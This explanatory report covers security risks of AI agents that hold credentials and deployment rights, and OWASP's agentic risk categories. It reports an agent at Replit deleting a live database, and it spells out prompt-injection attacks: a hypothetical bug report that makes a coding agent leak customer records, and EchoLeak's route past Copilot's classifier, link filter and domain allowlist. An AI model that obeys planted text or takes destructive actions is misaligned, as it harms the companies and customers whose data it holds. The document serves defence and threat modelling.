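# Security Risks of AI Agents with Credentials, Deployment Rights and Customer Data, and the OWASP Guidance on Them

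## What an AI agent holds when it is given access

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools, with some independence from its user. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, query databases and run cloud servers. Most of this work requires credentials, which are anything that proves a right of access to a system, such as a password, an API key (a secret string that one program sends to another to identify itself), a token or a cloud role. Anyone who can steer the agent can use the access its credentials give, and the agent can also do damage with them by mistake, without any attacker. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has sorted these risks into numbered categories.

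Suppose a company's developers run a coding agent that holds a token for 40 repositories on GitHub, the site where the company keeps its code (a repository is one project's files and their history). The agent also has a cloud role that can deploy software to production, meaning the live systems that customers use, and read access to the customer database. A developer asks it to fix a date format on the invoice page. The job needs only one repository, but the agent has all of this access when it starts. A coding agent is a fair example because 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks are coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

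### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and other agents follow much the same pattern. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a shell command that prints a file. The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

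The model only produces text. The harness and the tools carry out the actions, and they can attach a password or token to a request after the model has produced it, so an agent can use a credential that never appears in the model's prompt. Tool output, however, goes directly into the prompt and stays there. A web page fetched at step three is still in the prompt at step thirty, unless the conversation has grown so long that the harness has replaced it with a summary.

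Some tools are built into the agent, and others connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to link AI applications with outside systems. The agent uses an MCP client to connect to the tool's MCP server, which may run on the same computer or over the internet. In July 2026, the project's blog reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

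Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. Bolin notes that MCP tools run outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. If the invented company's agent reaches the customer database through an MCP server, the sandbox around its shell does not protect the customer records.

### Authentication, authorisation and scope

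Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. A credential's scope is the set of resources and actions it permits.

Web servers keep the first two apart with different error codes, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that deals with access, follows the same convention. A request with no valid token gets a 401 response, and one with a valid token whose scope is too small gets a 403. If an agent whose token has the scope "files:read" tries to write a file, the server should refuse with a 403 and name the missing scope, "files:write". When the client then asks for a new token, it should request the old scopes together with the new one, so that it does not lose access it still needs elsewhere. Over a long session, the token's scope can therefore grow well beyond what the current step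 requires.

A request with a valid token and sufficient scope goes through whether the developer wanted the action or an outsider manipulated the agent into attempting it, because neither check covers the reason for the request.

### What the common credentials permit

A GitHub personal access token is a string used in place of a developer's password. Whoever holds it can do what the developer can do, within the scopes the developer chose when creating it. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends the newer "fine-grained" kind, which covers a single owner's resources and can be restricted to named repositories and specific permissions. The older "classic" kind gives access to every repository the developer can reach, both personal ones and those in any organisation. Classic tokens are still used partly because fine-grained ones cannot do some things, such as work across several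 organisations at once. Either kind can last indefinitely if no policy forbids it, although GitHub deletes classic tokens after a year without use. If the invented company's agent runs on a classic token, it may have access to 40 repositories because one senior developer does, without anyone having chosen that number.

A GitHub App token belongs to software. An organisation registers an app, installs it on certain repositories and grants it certain permissions. The app proves its identity with a signed message and receives an installation token, which expires after an hour. The token request can name up to 500 repositories and a subset of the app's permissions, and GitHub never issues a token wider than the app's own grant. If the request leaves those fields blank, the token covers everything the app has been granted. For the invoice fix, the harness could request access to one repository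 out of 40, but if it didn't name that repository, it would get access to all 40 without any warning.

OAuth is the standard websites use to ask for access to someone's calendar or photos. In *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, Hardt (2012) explains that people previously gave their passwords to outside applications, which then had far more access than they needed. A user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others. In Hardt's example of how OAuth works, a printing service needs a user's photos. The user logs in at an authorisation server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. The printing service receives a grant, which is a record of that approval, and exchanges it for an access token with a stated scope and lifetime. It uses the token to get the photos from the photo site without ever seeing the password. Often it also receives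 a refresh token, which it can use to obtain more access tokens after the first one expires. An agent with a refresh token for a mailbox can therefore keep reading mail long after the user approved its access.

A cloud role has permissions but no password. AWS's *IAM roles* describes how a person or program "assumes" a role in Amazon's cloud and receives temporary credentials that last at most 12 hours. A permissions policy lists what the role can do and to which resources, and a separate trust policy lists who may assume it. One role can also assume another where the policies allow, so an agent may be able to use roles it does not hold at the start. The short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but it does little to restrain an agent that can assume the role again at any time.

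A deployment permission lets its holder put a new version of software into service. Most companies deploy through a build pipeline (CI/CD), an automated system that tests, packages and deploys code, often with access to secrets. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes the rules a team can set for deployment jobs. The team can require approval from one of up to six named people or groups, limit which branches (parallel versions of the code) can be deployed, and withhold production passwords from a job until it is approved. By default, administrators can bypass these rules, and the person who started a deployment can approve it. The rules also cover only jobs that run through GitHub. The invented company's agent has a cloud role that can deploy directly, so it could change the live systems without a review in GitHub.

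### Where the credentials sit

Many credentials sit in environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Commands that an agent runs usually inherit these variables, and when they do, a single command can print every key stored there. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that during a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, read all of the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. The story seems to rest on material from NordLayer, a security vendor, and is better evidence that such leaks can happen than of how often they do.

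Credentials are also usually kept in configuration files. Developers' command-line programs commonly save their logins in files in the user's home directory, and an agent that runs under the user's account can open those files unless a sandbox prevents it. On a cloud server, the credentials may not be in a file. Amazon can supply a role's temporary credentials to the server itself, and AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* states that they are then available to all applications on it, so an agent installed there also gets the server's role.

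A tool server can hold credentials on the agent's behalf. The Model Context Protocol specification makes authorisation optional. Where developers implement it, servers that communicate with the agent through the local machine's standard input and output take their credentials from the environment, while servers reached over the web should use OAuth tokens. These web servers must accept only tokens that an authorisation server issued for them, and must not pass other tokens along. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) points out that the specification does not cover how the server then logs in to the database or service behind it. That second login may grant much more access than the first. Keeping the database password on the tool server stops the model from printing it, but the model can still request anything the tool will do with it.

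The worst place for a credential is the model's context, the text the model receives at each step. A credential gets there when a user pastes it into the conversation or a command prints it. The harness then sends it to the model's provider with each further step, and the model can reproduce it in a code comment, a log or a web request.

### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model. Indirect injection requires no access to the conversation, because the attacker leaves the text in something the agent will fetch later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that this can be a web page, an email or a database record. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's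 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate.

SQL injection, an attack on databases, looks like the same problem. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database cannot interpret the input as a command. Language models offer no such separation; in David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". The harness turns the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched web page into one sequence of tokens (small chunks of text encoded as numbers, not access tokens), and the same layers of the model process all of it, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026)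 describes.

Prompts do carry labels. Codex marks each item with a role, and system and developer messages are supposed to outweigh the user's. Developers also train models to prioritize real instructions over text that only looks like instructions. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but a label works only as far as training has taught the model to respect it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reports that attackers have got models to follow planted text despite such training, and it classes most current methods as best-effort heuristics. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about delimiters and role labels, but expresses hope for designs in which untrusted text could inform a model without changing its goals or permissions. David C doubts that there will ever be a complete fix.

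An injection may fail. The survey of agent threats cites tests on coding agents, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, in which 50 to 80% of attacks succeeded. Those tests used models older than today's, and the success rate in a test built for attack doesn't measure everyday risk. The damage from a successful attack is easier to estimate. David C describes the worst case as whatever could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Security engineers use an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that an outsider tricks into using its own authority in this way.

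### How an agent differs from a service account

Software had its own accounts long before language models. Security teams call an account or key that belongs to software a non-human identity, and a company may have a great many of them. The invented company has one for its nightly backup, which can read the whole customer database. The backup script determines how the account is used, so an engineer can read the script and list every action it will take each night. The account's other permissions go unused unless somebody steals the key or exploits a bug.

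Nobody can write that list for an agent, because the model picks the actions while the agent runs. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) treats this control over which step comes next as central to what makes a system agentic. It warns that an agent can combine tools in ways that get around the limits on each one, for example by fetching sensitive data through one service and placing it in a reply that the wrong person can see. It adds that non-human identities may lack the session-based oversight of a human login. How far this applies depends on the design. Some agents follow a fixed workflow in which the model fills in a few blanks, much like the backup script, while the company's coding agent is at the other end of the range, where the model chooses the steps.

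Suppose the developer's request about the invoice page links to a customer's bug report, and the agent opens it, adding the report's text to the prompt. If the text contains a planted instruction and the model follows it, the next tool call can use any of the 40 repositories, the deployment role or the customer records, and every system involved will receive a valid credential. A model that misjudges the task can call the same tools even without a planted instruction. Least privilege, the old rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, therefore matters more for an agent than for a script.

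## The OWASP documents and how they classify agent risks

Programmers know OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, mainly for its Top 10 list of risks in web applications. It has no legal authority, but its lists matter because auditors use them to sort their findings and security companies use them to describe their products. Its GenAI Security Project writes the guidance on language models and agents.

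### From one entry to a set of documents

The project published its first Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications in 2023. Most entries concerned what a model reads and writes, but Excessive Agency concerned what the surrounding software lets a model do. It ranked eighth on the first list and sixth in the 2025 edition. As agents spread, the project's leaders decided that the subject needed more than one entry. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project "had already talked about excessive agency" but had to go deeper. They lead the team that did this, the Agentic Security Initiative, and its initials are the prefix in ASI01 to ASI10.

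The team's first document, *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations*, came out in February 2025 with fifteen numbered threats, T1 to T15. Version 1.1, from December 2025, added T16, which covers attacks on the protocols that link agents to tools and to each other, and T17, which covers compromised components. The document is a reference for threat modelling, in which developers examine a design for what could go wrong. OWASP gives them six questions to start from: whether the agent chooses its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, depends on authentication, needs people to work with it, and works alongside other agents. Each yes leads to a group of threats to consider. The invented company's coding agent chooses its own steps, uses tools and holds credentials, so its developers would begin with goal manipulation, tool misuse, privilege compromise and identity spoofing. They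 could leave the multi-agent threats aside until they connected a second agent.

Seventeen threats, each with several attack scenarios, make a long checklist, so the team also wrote a shorter one. OWASP launched the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 at a summit in London in December 2025. In *Agentic Security*, a set of slides hosted by the US standards agency NIST, Sotiropoulos (2026) presents the list as a compass to the most important risks, built on the longer taxonomy.

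OWASP kept adding to the set during 2026. OWASP's *Resources Library* describes *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* 2.01, from June, as a survey of frameworks, governance models and regulation. The third LLM Top 10 followed in August. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third in that list, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. In September, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification for enforcing rules while an agent runs. *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published on 10 November, is a guide for people who build and defend agents, covering architecture, access controls, supply chains and testing.

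The next London summit is on 9 December 2026. Releasing a new agent list there would follow last year's pattern, but OWASP has not announced one, even in its notice of the event. In early December, its library still offered the December 2025 edition.

### Excessive Agency

In the LLM list, Excessive Agency means that a system can take damaging actions when the model's output is wrong, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. OWASP traces it to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

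Functionality is what the agent's tools can do. The company's coding agent has a tool for querying the customer database, but it doesn't need that tool to change a date format. Permissions are what the account behind a tool is allowed to do. The agent needs to write to GitHub, but its token covers 40 repositories and the job involves one. Autonomy is how much the agent can do before a person checks. The agent's cloud role lets it release new software to customers without anyone's approval.

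Functionality and permissions are easy to confuse, and fixing one may not fix the other. Suppose a database tool gives the model a single function, "look up a customer", but logs in with an account that may also delete customers. Its permissions are excessive even though its functionality is modest, so if a bug in the tool lets a cleverly written query through, the database will carry out a deletion. If the tool instead has a "delete customer" function but logs in with a read-only account, the model may try to delete a record, but the database will reject the attempt. An engineer would much prefer the second arrangement, although removing the unused function as well takes little work.

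A company can check for Excessive Agency before anything goes wrong, because it depends on how the system was set up. The entry does not distinguish between the ways an agent can come to misuse its tools and permissions, which OWASP's agentic documents address. In its taxonomy, OWASP describes tool misuse (T2) and privilege compromise (T3) as partly covered by Excessive Agency, but lists them separately because agents keep memory between sessions, chain tools together, inherit permissions automatically and hand work to other agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's glossary page, likewise calls ASI03 the agentic evolution of Excessive Agency.

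### The ten agentic categories

The definitions below condense those in Sotiropoulos's slides, and the category names come from the published list. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, each entry in the Top 10 refers back to the T taxonomy. The T-numbers in the table, however, come from comparing the definitions in the two documents, so OWASP's own cross-references may differ in places. The last column marks the categories where harm depends most directly on credentials, the right to deploy or delete, or access to data.

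| Category | What goes wrong | Nearest T-numbers | Turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's goal with an attacker's | T6 | Data |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | T2 | Deployment rights, data |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with inherited, cached or leaked authority that it should not have | T3, T9, T14 | Credentials |
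| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a malicious or compromised tool, model, prompt or outside agent | T17 | Credentials, deployment rights |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code, often because of a crafted input | T11 | Credentials, deployment rights |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False entries in the agent's memory or reference material steer its later work | T1 | |
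| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | T12, T16 | |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents and grows as each acts on it | T5 | |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent's output looks reliable | T10, T15 | |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and goes on acting | T7, T13 | Deployment rights, data |

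Two of the seventeen threats do not clearly fit any of the ten entries. T4, resource overload, is an attack that exhausts an agent's computing power or its quota with an outside service. The LLM list covers largely the same problem under Unbounded Consumption. T8, repudiation and untraceability, means that the logs are too poor for anyone to reconstruct what an agent did. It is more a condition than an attack, and it makes every other threat harder to investigate.

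Some of the categories don't require an attacker. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI08 with a security agent that mistakes ordinary network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alert and isolate parts of the company's network, causing an outage. In the ASI09 example, by contrast, an attacker has planted a false entry in an assistant's memory. The assistant tells a finance employee that a supplier payment meets the company's policy, and the employee approves a fraudulent transfer.

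Credentials also matter in the rows where the cells are blank. A forged message from one agent to another does little damage if the receiving agent can't do anything important. The blog Security Horror reads much of the list this way, saying that goal hijacking matters because the agent already holds powerful credentials, and that tool misuse matters because the tools have cloud permissions behind them. For a company deciding what to fix first, this reading is more useful than treating the list as ten separate, equally important problems. A narrower credential limits the damage in nearly every row, whereas signing the messages between agents mostly helps with ASI07.

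### Telling ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03 apart

The three categories that come up most often with a credentialed agent are easy to confuse. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes ASI01 as malicious content altering an agent's objectives, ASI02 as the misuse of legitimate tools "due to ambiguous prompts, over-privilege, or poisoned inputs", and ASI03 as agents reusing, escalating or leaking inherited access. ASI02 seems to overlap with the other two, because poisoned inputs sound like ASI01 and over-privilege sounds like ASI03.

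The definitions do support a test, with one question for each category:

- Was the agent still trying to do what its user had asked? If planted content had given it a different goal, ASI01 applies.
- Did the agent use a tool it was entitled to use, but on the wrong target, with harmful inputs or in a harmful sequence? Then ASI02 applies.
- Did the action depend on access that the task, or the person asking, did not justify? Then ASI03 applies.

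More than one answer can be yes, but sometimes only one is. If a planted sentence causes the coding agent to tell the developer that the invoice page has no bug, the agent has adopted someone else's goal. It has not misused a tool or exceeded its permissions, so only ASI01 applies.

Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI02 with a tool that accepts instructions in ordinary language, such as "clean old items". An attacker words the input so that the agent treats valid records as old and deletes them. The same thing could happen without an attacker if an employee made a vague request and the agent misinterpreted "old". The agent would still be pursuing the employee's goal, using a tool and a permission meant for deleting records.

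Sotiropoulos's example for ASI03 is a coding assistant with a powerful GitHub token for managing repository settings. During a handover, the token leaks to a second agent that should have had only minor privileges. An attacker asks the second agent to make a private repository public, and it does. This is a new form of the confused deputy problem, because the agent used the token for someone who had no right to make that change. The attacker did not have to change the agent's goal, and the GitHub tool worked as designed.

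The distinction matters when choosing a fix. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI03 Identity Privilege Abuse*, from a security firm's blog, notes that ASI03 overlaps with ASI02 wherever a tool has too much privilege, but that the fixes belong at different layers. Limiting a deletion tool to ten records at a time helps with ASI02 but not with a leaked token, because whoever has the token can access GitHub without the tool.

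### One attack under several headings

An attacker could have written the customer's bug report that came with the invoice request. Below the description of the bug, in text too small for a human reader to notice, the attacker could ask whoever fixes the bug to copy the last 500 customer records into a test file and save it in the company's public documentation repository.

The agent opens the report, and the model treats the hidden text as part of its task. The agent now follows the attacker's instructions as well as the developer's, which is ASI01 (T6 in the longer taxonomy, and prompt injection in the LLM list). It then queries the customer database through a tool the company gave it, using valid read access, which is ASI02 (T2). Finally, it saves the file in the public repository. It can do this only because its token covers everything a senior developer can reach, although the task required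 access to only one private repository. This is ASI03 (T3). The attacker then downloads the file from a public web page without logging in.

Small changes to the story would bring in other categories. If the hidden text had come from a third-party tool's description, the attack would also be ASI04. If the text had told the agent to run a script, ASI05 would apply, and if the agent had saved the instruction to memory and repeated it with the next bug report, ASI06 would too. ASI09 would also apply if the developer had approved the change because the agent had summarized it only as "date format corrected". Excessive Agency describes the system before the attacker did anything. It had a database tool the job didn't need, a token with too broad a scope, and no check before publication.

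Without the database tool, the hijack would still have succeeded, but the agent would have found no customer records to steal. With a token for the invoice repository alone, the agent could still have copied the records, but only into a private repository that the attacker could not open. The company would have had to clean up the copy and answer questions about its own staff's access to it, which is far better than a public leak. A filter that caught the hidden text would have stopped the attack at the first step, but, as David C argued for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, nobody can count on catching every injection.

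### Who wrote the lists, and on what evidence

In its press release for the Agentic Top 10, OWASP (2025) says that more than 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed over more than a year. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments, but they may be counting more broadly. Sotiropoulos's slides list the nine members of the core team and the organisations that took part in a public consultation, including NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its financial regulator, JPMorgan, Airbus, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft.

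An expert review board of eleven also examined the list. The board includes one member from NIST and two from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Two members work for Microsoft, and one each for Cisco, Oracle, Amazon and the agent security firm Zenity. The press release also mentions the European Commission, but the slides show nobody from the Commission itself. They do describe one member, Alejandro Saucedo, as an adviser to the EU.

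The launch post says the risks are not theoretical and names a real event for six of the ten categories: ASI01, ASI02, ASI04, ASI05, ASI06 and ASI10. For ASI03 it mentions leaked credentials only in general terms, and it names no event for ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. At least four of the six events were demonstrations by security researchers, including EchoLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out private data. A demonstration proves that an attack works on a real product but can't show how often criminals use it, and nothing in the launch post suggests that the team ranked the agent risks by frequency.

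OWASP used incident data to help rank the risks in its August 2026 LLM list. ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, reports that the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers, which identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years the project had enough data to factor into its decisions. According to Constantin, the sorted incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote by practitioners for three quarters.

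That weighting leaves the vote firmly in charge. If OWASP put both on the same scale from 0 to 1 and took a weighted average, a risk's score would be

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

A risk that scored 0.9 in the vote and 0.2 in the incident record would get 0.725 overall. It would rank above a risk that scored 0.6 in the vote and 0.9 in the incident record, which would get 0.675. To overtake a risk that is ahead in the vote, another risk needs a lead more than three times as large in the incident record. A risk that was ahead of another by more than a third of the scale in the vote would therefore rank above it regardless of their incident scores.

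Prompt injection seems to have needed that protection. It came first again, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents. Invicti's vendor article *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) claims in its headline that the top risk "almost didn't make it". It also quotes OWASP as finding the disagreements between vote and data more instructive than the agreements.

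The voters may be right here. A vulnerability database records flaws in products. If a company's own agent reads a malicious email and leaks a file, the company may never find out, and may have no duty to publish the event if it does. The database would therefore badly undercount prompt injections of this kind. But experts can also overrate an attack that features in many conference talks, and giving incidents a quarter of the weight doesn't show whether the database undercounted these attacks or the voters overrated them.

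Excessive Agency does not have this problem. A later OWASP press release (2026) quotes Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity and a member of the agentic review board, as saying that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity sells protection for agents and so benefits from the finding, but his claim is easier to check than most vendor claims because it is about a specific dataset.

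### Criticisms of the categories

The bug report attack reasonably fell under three headings because it had three parts. OWASP's own documents also classify single incidents inconsistently, which is a bigger problem. The launch post uses Amazon Q, a coding assistant whose code an attacker had altered to include a destructive prompt, as its example of tool misuse. Version 1.1 of the taxonomy, released at the same time and supposedly synchronised with the Top 10, lists the same incident under supply chain attacks. The launch post's example of a rogue agent is a coding agent at Replit, a software company, that deleted a live database. The taxonomy lists this case under supply chain attacks too, which is hard to defend because nobody had tampered with a component.

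Outside firms also find that the categories overlap. The launch post puts an attack on GitHub's MCP server under the supply chain category, while Zealynx's *OWASP ASI01 Agent Goal Hijacking* counts it as goal hijacking. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, from ConstantX, a company that tests agents, lists one of its threats under ASI03, ASI04 and ASI10 together. Zealynx says that the OWASP standard tracks the overlap explicitly and that an audit report normally maps a finding to every relevant item. This suits an audit, which aims to miss nothing, but it makes statistics hard to interpret. A claim that some share of agent incidents are "ASI03" means little unless its author explains how they counted incidents with several labels.

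Another complaint is that OWASP has given old problems new names. Briefly's *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI* includes the objection that most of the original fifteen threats also occur in chatbots and other LLM systems, and that earlier OWASP documents already cover them. OWASP partly concedes this. Its taxonomy describes the threats as "either new or agentic variations of existing threats" and refers the reader to the matching LLM entries. The text of version 1.1 says the team left out a supply chain threat because the LLM list covers the subject, but the table a few pages later includes one as T17.

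Polygraf, another vendor, takes the opposite view and goes too far in calling ASI07, ASI08 and ASI10 completely new, with no counterpart in ordinary LLM or web security. Engineers have dealt with forged and replayed network messages for decades, and power grid operators know about cascading failures. The newer part of ASI07 is that a correctly signed message can still carry an instruction that the receiving model should not follow. ASI10 has the best claim to being new, because it includes T7, in which an agent adopts a harmful strategy without any malicious input. The critics are mostly right about ASI03, and their point is encouraging because companies already know a good deal about limiting what an account can do, and much of it applies to an agent's account.

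Engineers also complain that the lists name risks without saying how to build or test anything. A category such as "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" doesn't specify a test, so ConstantX had to write its own scenarios for each one, and it found that some parts could not be tested in its sandbox. For example, it can check whether an attacker can wear down a human approver with too many requests, but it can't test a person's general tendency to trust a machine, because the agent's software doesn't enforce that. Testing for gradual drift in an agent's behaviour would require observing the agent for a long time after deployment.

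OWASP has responded by publishing more documents. The November guide covers engineering, and a separate OWASP project, AIVSS, scores the severity of weaknesses. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 outside frameworks, so that a team can look up which existing requirements address a given risk. In a similar comparison with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, OWASP identified eight priority areas where the standard may need new or expanded requirements, particularly agent identity and containment at run time. These references make the criticism less fair than it was in December 2025, but they also give teams much more to read. They also show that OWASP's documents are not the only ones with gaps, since a team that follows the crosswalk from ASI03 to AIUC-1 may find that the standard says little about that risk.

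People who sell protection against agent risks have an obvious reason to want a long and alarming list of them, and some of the people behind OWASP's list work for security companies. Keren Katz, who co-leads the agentic list, works for Tenable, and Wilson is an executive at Exabeam. The GenAI project also takes money from sponsors such as F5 and WitnessAI, and it publishes a directory of security products. Several of the endorsements in the December 2025 press release also advertise the endorsers' products. The one from the company Human goes from praising the list to describing what the company's product can do within two sentences.

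Such a list would be hard to write without these people, because they see many of the attacks first, and the review board and public consultation gave outsiders a chance to object. The advice itself better shows how much the interest matters. Wilson's recommendations, which Constantin calls unglamorous, are read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. A company can do most of this with its existing access settings. The taxonomy also recommends anomaly detection, behavioural profiling and a second model to monitor the first. Vendors sell these as products, so a buyer should ask for independent test results before relying on them.

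## Hijacked instructions and the theft of customer data

The attacker planted text in the customer's bug report. The agent then logged in to the company's systems with valid credentials and put the records where the attacker could download them, so the attacker never logged in to any of those systems. Programmers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, and they knew about this problem long before language models existed.

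### The confused deputy

The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Anyone who ran Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns code into a form the machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used, in a file in its own directory. To let it update that file, the engineers had given it permission to write to any file in the directory, including the company's billing records.

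One user learned the billing file's name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy can't find a faulty line of code. The compiler could have refused to write debugging output to its own directory, but some users might have had a good reason to want it there. It could have refused only that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until the engineers added the extra permission. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the permission, and no way to specify which it was using for a particular file.

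Tymshare's engineers first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit its use. The user would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A user who may not write to the billing file has no such capability to pass on, so the trick fails without any checking of names.

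The invented company's coding agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It works for the developer but has its own permissions, and the systems it connects to check only those permissions. The compiler interpreted its user's input correctly but used the wrong authority to open the file. An agent goes wrong one step earlier, when the model mistakes a sentence in a bug report for a request. Capabilities can't prevent that mistake. If the developer gives the agent a capability for the invoice repository alone, a planted instruction can still make the agent damage that repository, though it can't reach the other 39.

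OWASP's taxonomy describes a confused deputy as an agent that has higher privileges than its user and carries out unauthorised actions for that user. It recommends checking that whoever submitted the prompt is authorised to take the action. This check would stop an employee from using an agent to look up colleagues' salaries, but it would not stop an outsider from hijacking the agent with instructions in an email. In that case, the person who submits the prompt is an honest employee who is authorised to see the data, and the agent may have no more privileges than that employee.

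### From planted text to stolen data

Agent goal hijack (ASI01) usually begins with text written by an outsider. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an office assistant that can summarise email threads. An attacker sends a message with a hidden instruction to a thread. The instruction has no effect until an employee asks the assistant to summarise the conversation. The whole thread then goes into the prompt, so the model receives both the employee's request and the attacker's instruction, which reads like a second request.

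If the model follows the second instruction, it plans to collect the earlier messages and attachments instead of summarising the thread. The assistant does this with the mailbox access it already needed for the summary. It then sends the collection to an outside address in an email that looks ordinary to the mail server.

A defender can intervene at any of these points. Screening the email or training the model to ignore it works only if the software recognises the hostile text. Limits on what the assistant may open or where it may send data apply even if nobody has noticed the attack.

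OWASP's taxonomy also includes a slower hijack, in which an attacker adds small sub-goals over time so that the agent drifts from its purpose while each step looks reasonable. In another of its scenarios, the attacker steals nothing but traps the agent in endless self-analysis so that it stops doing its job.

### EchoLeak

Sotiropoulos and colleagues chose EchoLeak, an unusually well-documented flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as their real example of ASI01. Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI systems, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how one email from any outside address could extract company data without the recipient clicking on anything.

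Copilot answered questions by searching the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adding relevant passages to the prompt. For the attack to work, one of these searches had to return the attack email. Aim's researchers therefore made the email long and had it cover many everyday office subjects, so that part of it was likely to match the employee's next question.

Microsoft had several defences in place, and the email got past four of them:

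- A classifier screened text for prompt injections. The researchers wrote the instructions as if to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let the email through.
- Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. An answer could therefore include a web address with stolen data inside it. The researchers made it the address of an image, because browsers load images without a click.
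- The page that displayed Copilot's answers could load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch any outside address on request, so the data went to Microsoft first and from there to the attacker.
- Copilot normally cited its sources, which would have pointed the employee to the strange email. The email asked it not to.

Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that gets a more privileged program to act for it. The Teams service was also a confused deputy, and closer to Hardy's original case. An outsider could use its place on the approved list even though the service did not interpret the meaning of any text.

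An attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files and messages Copilot had fetched. That is less than the whole mailbox, but the email contained a request for the most sensitive item available. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, gives two severity scores. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both scores are for an attack that requires no account and no action from the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also counted effects beyond the flawed component and a small risk to data integrity.

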